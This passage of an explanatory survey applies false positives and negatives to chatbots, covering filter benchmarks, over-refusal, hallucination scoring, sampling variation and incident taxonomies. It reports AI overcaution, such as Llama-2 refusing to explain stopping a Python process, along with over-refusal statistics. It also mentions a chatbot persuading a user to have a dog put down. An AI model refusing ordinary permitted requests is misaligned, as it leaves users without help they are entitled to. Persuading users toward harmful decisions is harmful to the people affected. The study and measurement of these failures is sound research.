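| Detector of AI-written text | A language model wrote the text | Nobody, since it is a fact about the text's origin | Accuses a human writer | Passes machine text as human |
| Chatbot that can refuse | The request is harmful | The developer, or whoever built the test | Refuses a harmless request | Helps with a harmful one |

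A detector of AI-written text is an ordinary two-label classifier whose inputs include a generator's output. If a university wrongly accuses a student because of a detector's result, the error is the detector's, and the case is more like the ETS language tests than like a chatbot's false statement. The condition is harder to apply when a student writes an essay and a chatbot tidies the grammar. Until someone decides how much machine editing makes an essay AI-written, the detector's label for that essay is neither right nor wrong.

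### Filters and real incidents

Many developers put a filter between the chatbot and the user. In *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how many publicly reported chatbot failures existing filters would have caught. They reviewed over 700 incidents from the AIID and other sources and kept 68 conversations for which they had credible evidence and most of the wording. They then made a safe version of each conversation by having GPT-4o draft better chatbot replies and a person edit them. In one original conversation, Meta's BlenderBot answers "Who is a terrorist?" by naming a Dutch politician. In the safe version, it defines the word.

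They then ran ten moderation systems and three general-purpose language models on all 136 conversations. These are eight of the thirteen results, with the percentages in the third column recalculated from the published counts:

| System | Unsafe conversations caught (of 68) | Safe conversations flagged (of 68) | Share of alarms that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 8 (12%) | 0 (0%) | 0% |
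| LlamaGuard with PromptGuard | 29 (43%) | 12 (18%) | 29% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 (49%) | 1 (1%) | 3% |
| Lakera | 38 (56%) | 33 (49%) | 46% |
| LangchainEval | 47 (69%) | 8 (12%) | 15% |
| LLMGuard | 52 (76%) | 35 (51%) | 40% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 (88%) | 3 (4%) | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 61 (90%) | 5 (7%) | 8% |

Le Jeune and colleagues label the last column "FPR", but a false positive rate is normally the share of safe conversations that a filter flags, which for LLMGuard is 51%, not 40%. As with the yellow lights on the motorway, the difference matters because unsafe conversations make up half of this test but are probably much rarer in use. If one conversation in 1,000 were unsafe, about 97% of the alarms from Azure's filter would be false, compared with 3% in this test. The 97% is a rough estimate, since one false alarm in 68 safe conversations is compatible with a true rate as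 high as 8%.

The test procedure probably makes some of the filters look better than they are. Most of them could not process a whole conversation, so Le Jeune and colleagues gave them single messages. In the unsafe versions they checked the user's messages as well as the chatbot's, but in the safe versions they checked only the chatbot's. The user's messages are the same in both. A filter that flagged the word "terrorist" in the user's question would therefore be counted as catching the BlenderBot incident and as raising no false alarm on the safe version, even if it detected nothing in the chatbot's reply.

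The misses also need careful interpretation, because they were counted by RealHarm's definition of unsafe and not the filters' own. RealHarm's ten hazard categories include misinformation, which accounts for more than a third of the incidents, and damage to the company's brand, such as from a sarcastic tone. Le Jeune and colleagues point out that a filter can't detect fabrications without a reliable source of facts, and that generic filters have no information about what a particular company wants its chatbot to avoid. OpenAI's filter missed 60 of 68 conversations by RealHarm's definition, but it may have missed far fewer by OpenAI's own policy. The prompts for GPT-4o and Claude included RealHarm's hazard definitions, which probably explains part of their lead.

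The terms "false positive" and "false negative" fit filters well, but a filter's miss rate means little without the policy it was measured against. Le Jeune and colleagues warn against treating their 68 incidents as a quantitative benchmark.

### Refusing harmless requests

When a chatbot refuses a request, it is treating the request as harmful, so a refusal can be counted as a positive classification. Refusing a harmless request, known as over-refusal, is then a false positive. For example, Llama-2 was asked "How do I kill a Python process?", which means how to stop a program, and it declined to explain how to "harm or kill any living being, including a Python process".

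Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured this in 21 open-weight models on four sets of English prompts, which gave them more than 7.1 million replies. Two of the tested models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-32B, also served as judges and labelled every reply as a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe answer. The two main rates are

$$\text{ORR}=\Pr(\text{refusal}\mid\text{harmless prompt}),\qquad \text{HCR}=\Pr(\text{unsafe answer}\mid\text{harmful prompt})$$

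Because there are three kinds of reply, these two rates don't come from a two-by-two table, though they resemble a false positive rate and a false negative rate. A reply that corrects the premise of a harmful prompt counts as a success even though it isn't a refusal. Neither rate includes unsafe answers to harmless prompts.

On OR-Bench, which tests models with harmless prompts that look risky, over-refusal ranged from 0.04% for Mistral-7B to 40.70% for Airavata-7B. Four models show how differently the two errors can combine:

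| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between the two rates (−0.032) and concluded that a model's refusal rate predicts essentially nothing about how easily it helps with harmful requests. That conclusion depends heavily on one model, Airavata. Without it, their OR-Bench figures give a correlation of about −0.4, which suggests that models that refuse more tend to help less with harmful requests, although 20 models are too few to be sure. Their weaker claim, that a tester has to measure both errors, holds with or without Airavata. Qwen did well on both errors, and Airavata did badly on both.

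The rate also depends on the test. Llama-3.1-8B refused 0.53% of harmless prompts in one of the four sets and 8.61% in another. The two judges' labels agreed well for over-refusal (a kappa of 0.847), but their harmful-compliance rates for the models correlated at only 0.356. On the set where Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.61% of harmless prompts, one judge put its harmful compliance at 0.11% and the other at 1.12%. False positives are apparently easier to count here than false negatives, because people and models recognize a refusal more readily than they agree on what is harmful.

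None of the 21 is a closed commercial model, and most are small and old by 2026 standards. Figures for commercial models come mainly from their developers. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on Anthropic's model card, reports that Claude models refused 0.05% (Sonnet 4.5), 0.13% (Opus 4.1) and 0.23% (Opus 4.5) of benign requests. Opus 4.5 mostly refused prompts about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking. These rates aren't comparable with the OR-Bench ones because Anthropic chose its own prompts. On cybersecurity tests of its coding tool, Anthropic reported a familiar trade-off in the later model Sonnet 5, which refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

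Someone has to decide which requests are harmless, and that decision can change. In July 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Opus 5 had among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. In the same document, it said the model's safeguards now let every user search source code for security flaws but still block searches of compiled programs. Refusing to look for a flaw in source code could therefore be correct for an earlier model and a false positive for Opus 5.

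Test builders decide whether a request is benign before any judge sees a reply. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) tells its judge, GPT-5.1, that the request is benign and has it decide only whether the model denied it. If the builders mislabelled a harmful request as benign, GPT-5.1 would count a sensible refusal as an error.

### Replies that neither refuse nor comply

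Suppose a chatbot responds to the question about killing a Python process with a pleasant paragraph on what a process is. It hasn't refused, and it hasn't explained how to stop one. Published schemes disagree about what to call this:

- *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) would call it partial compliance, meaning general information that the user can't act on, without any statement of refusal. In its user study, it groups such replies with refusals.
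- *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) reserves "partial compliance" for replies that deliver a recognizable part of the task. A paragraph that delivers none of it would be implicit non-compliance, which the reader has to infer.
- Al Hasan and Biswas told their judges to label a reply a refusal if it "evaded the prompt" and safe compliance if it was benign and helpful. A judge could defend either label.

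People find partial refusals hard to classify, even within one scheme. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), annotators agreed on only 48.57% of partial refusals, and automatic labelling found 41.67% of them.

This can distort a trend. If a developer retrained a model so that eight of every ten unwarranted refusals became vague paragraphs, a judge who looks for refusal wording would report an 80% fall in false positives, even though users would be no closer to an answer. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026), which tests whether attaching an image changes how likely a model is to answer, acknowledges a similar limitation. Its judges score only refusal and harm, so if the image made a model reframe its answers, the scores would change only when the reframing affected whether a reply counted as a refusal or as harmful.

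People can at least argue about how to label these replies, because the tester has asked whether the request is harmful. Often nobody has asked such a question. If the café owner wants to know whether she can leave her lease early and the chatbot explains how to renew it, the reply answers the wrong question. The chatbot neither reported nor missed a condition, so a developer would learn from the label "false negative" only that something went wrong.

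### Invented facts

Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, and all three answered incorrectly. One answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", another named an investment fund, and the third answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". These errors resemble false positives, since each chatbot reported something that doesn't exist.

The question didn't state a condition. An investigator can invent one afterwards, such as "PGGB stands for Perfect Guard Group Buy", and then the third answer is a false positive. The same answer also left out the true meaning, so it is a false negative for the condition that PGGB has that meaning. The confusion matrix has a similar ambiguity when a detector reports a red light as yellow. An engineer can settle that case by choosing a label of interest from a short list, but the list of possible conditions for an open-ended answer is endless.

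The false positive rate is harder to apply to open-ended generation than the label "false positive". The rate is the number of false alarms divided by the number of cases where the condition was absent, including those the system correctly left unflagged. For PGGB, the correctly unflagged cases would be all the wrong expansions the chatbot could have given but didn't, and nobody can count them. A tester can still compute the share of a model's claims that are false, because this requires only the claims it made. Reports that give a "false positive rate" for hallucination usually have to mean something like this share.

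Invented details are not always errors. *Artificial intelligence in perioperative medicine education* describes a language model that played a patient for medical training. The two clinicians who had written the cases also judged the model's answers. When a question went beyond the script, they accepted either a medically plausible invented detail or "I don't have that information at the moment." They counted an invented detail as a fault only if it contradicted the rest of the case.

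The terms "false positive" and "false negative" still apply when a language model has to choose from a fixed list. In *Bridging the computational-experimental gap*, a model sorted research abstracts by whether they gave positive evidence for a possible Alzheimer's treatment. Experts checked 50 of its decisions and disagreed with nine. All nine were false negatives, in which the model answered "Neutral" and the experts would have answered "Positive". The paper calls the opposite mistake a "positive hallucination" and reports none. "False positive" would be clearer, because the task had a stated condition and experts who could judge whether an abstract met it.

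### Abstention as a third outcome

Any of the three chatbots could have replied that it didn't know what PGGB meant. That reply would have been neither correct nor false, but most tests don't count it as a separate category. Of ten widely used benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave "I don't know" no credit. On such a test, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores, on average, a tenth of a point more than an honest "I don't know".

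They proposed telling the model a confidence threshold $t$ in the prompt and scoring it accordingly. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and an error costs $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model's best answer has a probability $p$ of being correct, its expected score for answering is

$$p\cdot 1-(1-p)\cdot\frac{t}{1-t}$$

Answering pays when this is above 0, the score for abstaining. Multiplying by $1-t$, which is positive, gives

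$$p(1-t)>(1-p)\,t\;\;\Longleftrightarrow\;\;p-pt>t-pt\;\;\Longleftrightarrow\;\;p>t$$

With $t=0.75$, the penalty for an error is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. At 80% confidence, the expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so the model should answer. At 70% it is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the model should abstain, and at exactly 75% answering and abstaining have the same expected score. (The 2025 preprint mistakenly gives the penalty for this threshold as 2, which would make answering worthwhile at any confidence above two-thirds. The version in *Nature* gives 3.) Setting $t=0$ removes the penalty and restores the ordinary test, in which a guess never lowers the score.

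Some human exams, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have long penalized wrong answers in this way. Kalai and colleagues add that the penalty should be stated in the prompt and used in the best-known benchmarks, not only in specialist hallucination tests.

To see whether this changes which methods look good, Kalai and colleagues used 4,326 factual questions to test a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers are inconsistent. For GPT-5, without any rubric in the prompt, the safeguard lowered accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. But the published scores imply that wrong answers also fell, from about 44% to about 14%. With a penalty of 1 point per error, the average score therefore rose from 0.05 to 0.28. When the prompt stated the rubric, the safeguard improved the scores of all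 four models tested, at every penalty.

Even with the threshold stated, all four models scored below zero at $t=0.75$ and $t=0.9$ without the safeguard. A program that answered "I don't know" to everything would have scored higher.

The rule leaves out several distinctions. It penalizes every error equally, although Kalai and colleagues note that a wrong capacity limit for a lift is far worse than a wrong acronym. It gives 0 for abstaining whether or not the model had the information, although the clinicians with the simulated patient recorded that difference. Real users also rarely state a threshold. Kalai and colleagues call the three outcomes a "false trichotomy" for some of these reasons, but defend it as better than a false dichotomy.

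### Classifiers with a reject option

Engineers have long built classifiers with a reject option, which lets the system return no label when it is unsure and pass the case to a person. The practice predates chatbots; C. K. Chow published an analysis of the best rule for when to abstain in 1970.

Let the penalty be 0 for a correct label, 1 for an error, and $d$ for a rejection, where $d$ is between 0 and 1. If the most likely label has a probability $p$ of being correct, giving it has an expected penalty of $1-p$. The classifier should answer when this is less than $d$, or equivalently when $p>1-d$. If the penalty for handing a doubtful picture to a person is a quarter of the penalty for a mistake, the yellow-light detector should give a label only when the label's probability of being correct is above 75%.

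Kalai and colleagues use the same rule. Subtracting each of their scores from 1 and multiplying by $1-t$ gives a loss of 0 for a correct answer, $1-t$ for an abstention and 1 for an error, so their threshold is Chow's with $d=1-t$. They describe penalties for errors as a "classic approach" and don't claim to have invented the rule.

Applying the rule to generated text is harder, mostly because $p$ is harder to estimate. A classifier computes a score for each label, and if it is well calibrated, the top score is the probability that the label is right. A language model divides its probability among different wordings of the same answer. "The notice period is three months" and "You must give three months' notice" may each have a low probability even if the model puts nearly all its probability on answers that say three months. Kalai and colleagues propose a test that doesn't require $p$, which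 is to state several thresholds in turn and check whether the model's accuracy and error rate change as they should.

Rejection is also harder to recognize in a chatbot's answer. A classifier with a reject option returns a separate code for "no label", and a tester can count those codes. A chatbot may tell the café owner, "I think it's three months, but do check the lease." If the true period is one month, someone has to decide whether the chatbot gave a wrong answer or abstained.

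## Random sampling and the counting of failures

If the café owner asks the chatbot about her notice period again, she may get a different answer, because chatbots usually sample their output. A mistake may appear only once in ten thousand tries, which makes it hard to count and its cause harder to find.

### How a model picks the next token

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, explain sampling with an invented customer-support agent, a program in which a language model chooses actions as well as words. A customer writes about a refund, and the model gives each possible next token a score. Real models score tens of thousands of tokens or more, but this one has only four, each of which stands for an action. The software turns the scores into probabilities with the formula

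$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how evenly the probability spreads. A random draw then picks one token.

| Action | Score | $T=0.5$ | $T=1$ | $T=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask for clarification | 1.0 | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
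| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

Suppose the customer is entitled to the refund, so denying it would be a failure. The probability of a denial rises roughly a hundredfold across the table, from 0.08% to 7.9% before rounding, although the trained model stays the same. Other settings remove unlikely tokens altogether. Top-k sampling, for example, keeps only the k most likely tokens, and with k set to 3 the agent never denies this request.

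The model adds each chosen token to the text and uses it when scoring the next one, so one early draw can affect everything that follows. In an agent, an early draw can lead to a different database query or a different decision about a refund.

The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm whose output looks random but depends entirely on its starting state. A number called the seed sets that state. A developer who has logged the seed and can recreate all the other conditions can therefore replay a failure exactly.

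### Why answers vary at temperature zero

As the temperature approaches zero, nearly all the probability goes to the highest-scoring token. The formula divides by the temperature, so it is undefined at zero, and software usually handles "temperature 0" by taking the top token every time. With no random draw, the same prompt should give the same answer.

In practice, a model often gives different responses to the same prompt even at temperature 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes sending "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 texts had the same first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 of them went on to give the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York", and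 the other eight gave it as "New York City".

The variation comes from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change a sum. If a program starts with $10^{20}$, adds 0.1 and then subtracts $10^{20}$, it gets 0, but if it subtracts $10^{20}$ before adding 0.1, it gets 0.1. A server handles several users' requests together as a batch, and for speed it adds numbers in an order that depends on the batch's size. One user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. *LLM-42* (2026) gives the same explanation. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out that the effect on each score is tiny and changes the output only when the top two tokens have almost equal scores.

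When engineers at Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 Feynman texts matched. Many engineers had blamed the variation on parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order. The lab showed that this was not the main reason, since repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip gave identical results. Developers can remove this kind of variation, but doing so slows the system. In a speed test on a smaller model, the best version took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

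Both birthplaces given for Feynman are correct, so the 80 texts are not evidence of 80 kinds of error. But when a true and a false statement are nearly tied, the model could produce either one for the same reason. A harmless answer on a rerun at temperature 0 therefore does not show that the original report was wrong. Hydari and Iqbal list further sources of variation outside the model, such as retrieved documents, live web pages and changes of model version. Because of these, entering the same visible prompt may not repeat the trial.

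### Two failure rates

A chatbot's overall failure rate is the average of its per-prompt failure rates over the prompts that users send:

$$R=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,[\,r(x)\,]$$

For a classifier that always gives the same label to the same input, $r(x)$ is either 0 or 1, and $R$ is the share of inputs it gets wrong. For a chatbot, $r(x)$ can be anything in between.

Two chatbots can have the same overall failure rate of 1% but fail in different patterns. A consistent chatbot always fails on 1% of prompts and never on the rest, while an erratic one has a 1% chance of failing on any prompt. A tester who runs 10,000 prompts once each will find about 100 failures in either. If the tester reruns the failed prompts, the consistent chatbot will fail on all of them again, and the erratic one on about one.

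A user who gets a bad answer from the erratic chatbot can nearly always get a good one by asking again, but asking the consistent chatbot again is useless. A developer can collect the prompts that the consistent chatbot fails on and look for a common feature, but the erratic chatbot's failures aren't tied to particular prompts.

Repeated trials are easiest when each answer is a single letter, as in the multiple-choice tests that *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) used to measure how consistently models answer. With open-ended answers, the wording or even the content can change while the outcome stays the same. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, and in ten trials it counted either two or three Ds in DEEPSEEK, but every answer was wrong. Kalai and colleagues got similar results on the letter count from Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, including answers as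 high as 6 and 7.

Even these few trials give a lower bound on $r(x)$. Three failures in a row have a probability of $r^3$, which is below 5% if $r$ is below 37%. The probability of ten in a row is below 5% if $r$ is below 74%. So by the usual 95% standard, DeepSeek-V3's failure rate was at least 37% on the birthday and at least 74% on the letter count. Its answers varied a lot, but it resembled the consistent chatbot more than the erratic one.

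### Failures too rare for a test to find

Suppose a chatbot fails in one conversation in 10,000 and holds 10 million conversations. It will fail about 1,000 times. Before release, a tester tries 1,000 conversations. If each has a probability $p$ of failing, independently of the others, the chance of seeing at least one failure in $n$ conversations is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p=0.0001$ and $n=1{,}000$, the chance of seeing at least one failure is about 9.5%. The tester will see no failures about 90% of the time, even though 1,000 users will encounter one.

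A clean test does still put a limit on the failure rate. If $p$ were high enough, a test with no failures would be very unlikely, and statisticians usually draw the line at 5%. Setting $(1-p)^n=0.05$ and taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx-3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so the limit is

$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

This is the rule of three. Applied to the same 10 million conversations, it gives:

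| Conversations tested, with no failures | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures at that limit | Chance that a test this size catches a 1-in-10,000 failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 | 30,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,333 | 3,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 95% |
| 100,000 | 1 in 33,333 | 300 | Over 99.9% |

The rule assumes that the test conversations are independent and resemble real ones. Running one prompt 30,000 times bounds the failure rate for that prompt only. The rule also assumes that the tester recognizes every failure. If an automatic judge misses half of them and finds none in 30,000 conversations, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 5,000.

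### Telling arbitrary errors from consistent ones

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) used repeated sampling to detect one kind of error, the confabulation. They define it as a claim that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes correctly answered KRAS G12C, a protein variant, and sometimes answered G12D.

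Their method samples several answers to a question, ten in their main tests, and sorts them into clusters by meaning. Two answers share a cluster if each implies the other, which another language model can judge. Semantic entropy then measures how widely the answers spread over the clusters:

$$SE=-\sum_k p(C_k)\ln p(C_k)$$

Here $p(C_k)$ is the share of the probability in cluster $k$, or the share of the sampled answers if the model's probabilities aren't available. If all ten answers about the café owner's lease mean "three months", whatever their wording, the entropy is 0. If five mean three months and five mean one month, it is 0.69. If all ten have different meanings, it is 2.30.

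Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy scored 0.790 on AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher value than a randomly chosen right one. A coin flip would score 0.5, and entropy based on exact wording scored 0.691. The clustering sometimes separated answers that should have been grouped. It treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers to a question about the launch of a television service, so the model looked uncertain when it was not. It also grouped answers that should have been separate, according to OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), a blog post from the researchers' group at Oxford. Asked which organ encephalitis inflames, the model gave "brain" and "central nervous system", and the method counted them as one answer. The group estimates that the method takes about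 ten times as much computation as answering once. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) offers an estimate that takes less computation and uses a single internal state of the model, but this requires access to the model's internals.

A low entropy doesn't mean the answer is right. Sebastian Farquhar said so in a news release from the University of Oxford (2024): "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025) gives an example. Asked to divide a third by a half, a model kept dividing 3 by 0.5 and answering 6 instead of two-thirds, with an entropy of 0. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found many such confident errors even on questions where the model had the right knowledge.

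Later tests suggest that consistent errors are common, though how common is less clear. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), a small Llama model gave ten identical answers for about 12% of its hallucinations on one question set. In *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026), all the sampled answers fell into one cluster for 39% to 99% of the questions that produced hallucinations, depending on the dataset. With GPT-5.4, standard semantic entropy scored only 0.48 to 0.62, sometimes no better than chance.

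Some of this probably comes from how Pawar and colleagues clustered the answers. They converted each answer into numbers and merged answers whose numbers were similar enough, without checking whether the answers implied each other. Two financial summaries that differed in one figure could therefore easily land in the same cluster. On the dataset of financial summaries, where the 99% occurred, standard semantic entropy scored 0.49 for GPT-5.4, while a variant that used the same similarity scores without sorting answers into clusters scored 0.75. The answers evidently differed, and the clustering hid the differences. The 12% figure doesn't have this problem, because it counts identical texts.

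*HACK* (2025) found that even more hallucinations looked certain when the answers were sampled at a temperature of 0.5 instead of 1. Whether an error counts as arbitrary or consistent can therefore depend on the temperature.

Coders can easily misapply the term "confabulation" because papers define it differently. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* uses it for errors that persist through every rewording and sampling setting. This is almost the reverse of the 2024 definition, although Yarin Gal is an author of both papers. The sotorasib answer is a confabulation in the 2024 sense but a semantic illusion under the newer scheme, because the model sometimes gets it right. If the answer of 6 survived every rewording, it would be a confabulation under the newer scheme but not under the 2024 definition. The newer labels also depend on how thoroughly the investigator tests. One more rewording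 can change a confabulation to a semantic illusion by producing a correct answer, and further testing cannot reverse the change.

### Variants in the incident database

Incident databases have to decide how many entries to give a repeated failure. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, illustrated this problem with a non-generative system. The AIID had received at least nine reports about face recognition at Israeli checkpoints for Palestinians. If the system misidentified people and every case came to light, editors would have to investigate and classify each one separately, which would soon overwhelm them.

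"Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants" proposed the incident variant, an incident that involves the same system and causes as one already in the database and results in similar harms. Each later misidentification at the checkpoints would be a variant of the first. The paper also applied the idea to text and image generators such as GPT-3 and Stable Diffusion, because these models can produce thousands of incidents that nobody reports.

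Every variant gets an identifier made up of the numbering authority, the incident number and the variant number. If someone found a third case like the "good morning" arrest, with the same translator and cause, it might become AIID:72.3. A plain incident number still refers to the original event, so older citations keep working. The prefix lets other countries' databases issue their own numbers.

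Two years later, when the database held more than 750 incidents, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) called the same difficulty "multiplicity" in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*. They observed that a chatbot with millions of monthly users can affect thousands of people even if it rarely hallucinates. Some car accidents raise a similar problem because reports about the same vehicle model often lack the technical details needed to tell one failure from another.

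Variants save editors work, but the definition is harder to apply to chatbots than to face recognition. Variants must have the same causes and similar harms. News reports seldom establish the cause of even the first incident, and one prompt can lead to very different harms. A prompt about a local politician might produce a wrong birthday in one sample and an invented criminal conviction in another. These would not count as variants even if they had the same cause.

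A count of variants also doesn't measure either failure rate. Forty variants could come from forty different prompts or from forty users who sent the same prompt. They could be forty failures in a thousand conversations or in ten million, and the database doesn't record the conversations that went well.

### The event, the tendency and the cause

A coder can treat the failure as either the one bad answer or the system's tendency to give such answers. The date, the victim and the damage are details of the one answer. Most of the causes in GMF, such as limited training data, are causes of the tendency, since they help explain why a bad answer was as likely as it was but not why it appeared on a particular day.

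The AIID can record a tendency before it is known to have hurt anyone. McGregor and colleagues call this an "issue", a harm that an AI system has yet to cause or that nobody has yet detected. They took the idea from computer security, where a catalogue can list a software flaw before anyone has exploited it. Once the first harm occurs, an incident entry covers the event, and its causal labels must also describe the tendency.

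Paeth and colleagues describe causation as a counterfactual, meaning that the harm would not have happened without the AI system's behaviour. They warn that this may be impossible to establish. A sampled failure can easily meet the test, since the support agent would have looked up the order instead of denying the refund if it had drawn a different token. But the same reasoning makes an unlucky draw the cause of every sampled failure, which is of little use to a developer. Blocking the one seed that led to the denial would not change the failure rate.

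It is more useful to ask what would change the rate. In Hydari and Iqbal's example, 10,000 requests like this one would lead to about 790 denials at a temperature of 2 and 190 at a temperature of 1. The higher setting accounts for about 600 of the 790, but nobody could tell from one customer's transcript whether her denial was one of the 600. The temperature is therefore only a probable cause of any one denial, even though it is a well-established cause of the denials as a group. GMF's "potential" label fits this case fairly well, although Pittaras and McGregor designed it for missing evidence and the evidence here could be complete.

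A single genuine transcript shows that the failure rate $r(x)$ was above zero, but not how far above, because people report the shocking answer and not the thousands of ordinary ones. If an investigator reruns the prompt 300 times and sees no failure, the transcript could still be accurate, but by the rule of three the rate is probably below 1%, provided that the system and its settings haven't changed.

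### Random failure in hardware

Someone who works on hardware might see a per-prompt failure rate as just another failure rate and conclude that incident taxonomies need nothing new. Relays and memory chips also fail at random, and engineers have never needed to explain why a relay failed at a particular time. They record the type of part, how it failed and how often such parts fail in a given number of hours.

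Relay failures and chatbot failures can be counted in the same way. The formula for the chance of seeing a failure and the rule of three apply to both, and so does dividing failures by the amount of use. Hardware can also fail without leaving a broken part to examine, as when a stray particle flips a bit in a memory chip without damaging the chip.

Majority voting, the usual remedy, carries over less well to language models. Engineers often install three copies of a component and go with the majority. If each fails independently 1% of the time, at least two fail together only about 0.03% of the time. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) applies this idea to language models by running a step several times and taking the consensus, and claims that its design "guarantees" reliable outputs. Voting would work very well on the erratic chatbot, but the consistent one would still fail 1% of the time. Nor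 would voting have helped DeepSeek-V3 count the Ds. The identical wrong answers in the later tests of semantic entropy suggest that real models make many errors that voting can't remove. Voting also works only when good answers can agree, and three good notes declining a wedding invitation may have little in common.

Safety engineers distinguish random hardware failures, such as a worn relay, from systematic ones, such as a design mistake that causes a failure whenever certain conditions recur. A bad answer sampled from a chatbot has features of both. It occurs at random, but its probability comes from the model's training and settings, which every copy of the chatbot shares. Moving the chatbot to a new server therefore leaves that probability essentially unchanged, whereas replacing a worn relay fixes the machine.

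## Taxonomies built from generative AI incidents

A per-prompt failure rate counts bad outputs, but many reported harms from generative AI occur when the model produces what the user wanted. A fraudster who clones a company director's voice, for example, can do more harm with a more convincing recording. A taxonomy built from incidents has to cover such misuse as well as errors like false statements and mistranslations.

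### Coding 499 incidents

For *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) combined the AIID with the AIAAIC repository, which Raji and colleagues had also used. They reviewed the combined list by hand and kept the 499 incidents in which a generative system was at fault. They left out the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor because software compiles it and its definition of an incident is broader.

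For each incident, two of the researchers recorded the type of output, up to two groups that were harmed, up to two types of harm, and every failure mode that contributed. They trained on a random tenth of the incidents, coded the rest separately, and met periodically to settle every disagreement. Because the published codes were settled by discussion, they don't show how often two coders working alone would agree. When a report left it unclear whether harm had occurred, the coders assumed it had. For example, a chatbot convinced a user to have their dog put down, and the coders treated the decision as a mistake, although nobody had established that it was.

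Li and colleagues define a failure mode broadly enough to include what developers, users and social structures do, as well as what the system does. They found 14:

| Group | Incidents | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 112 | Problematic data collection and use (86), poor training data (25), resource demands (3) |
| Development and evaluation | 118 | Hallucination (56), failure to comply with contextual norms (36), lack of robustness against adversarial prompting (19), failure of safety guardrails (13), failure of commonsense reasoning (2) |
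| Release | 9 | Unanticipated use (6), lack of transparency about capabilities or limitations (3) |
| Use | 301 | Malicious use (198), undisclosed or unwelcome use (80), improper use (23), contested use (7) |

The group totals add up to 540, which is 41 more than the number of incidents, because one incident can have more than one failure mode. When someone submitted AI-invented citations to a court, for example, the coders recorded both hallucination and improper use.

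Malicious use accounts for 40% of this collection, but its share of all harm from generative AI is unknown. Li and colleagues warn that the press may overreport sensational harms such as deepfakes, which are fabricated images, recordings or videos of real people. Companies seldom publish the faults they find in their own tests, and employees may hide their use of AI at work. Both databases record single events, so they are also likely to miss harms that build up slowly.

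The reports are also weak evidence of causes. In their May 2025 preprint, Li and colleagues wrote that use-related issues "caused" most of the incidents. In the published version, they say only that most incidents are "associated with" such failures, and they call the analysis "strictly correlative". A failure mode in their taxonomy is therefore a weaker claim about cause than a GMF cause that an annotator has marked "known".

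### Dividing implementation failures

Li and colleagues started from the taxonomy of Raji and colleagues, which concentrates on engineering failures, and adapted it to generative AI. They divided its category of implementation failures into three:

- *Hallucination*: the system presents false, misleading or inaccurate claims as facts.
- *Failure of commonsense reasoning*: the system makes errors because it lacks logic or common sense.
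- *Failure to comply with contextual norms*: the system doesn't meet users' expectations, for instance because it produces gibberish.

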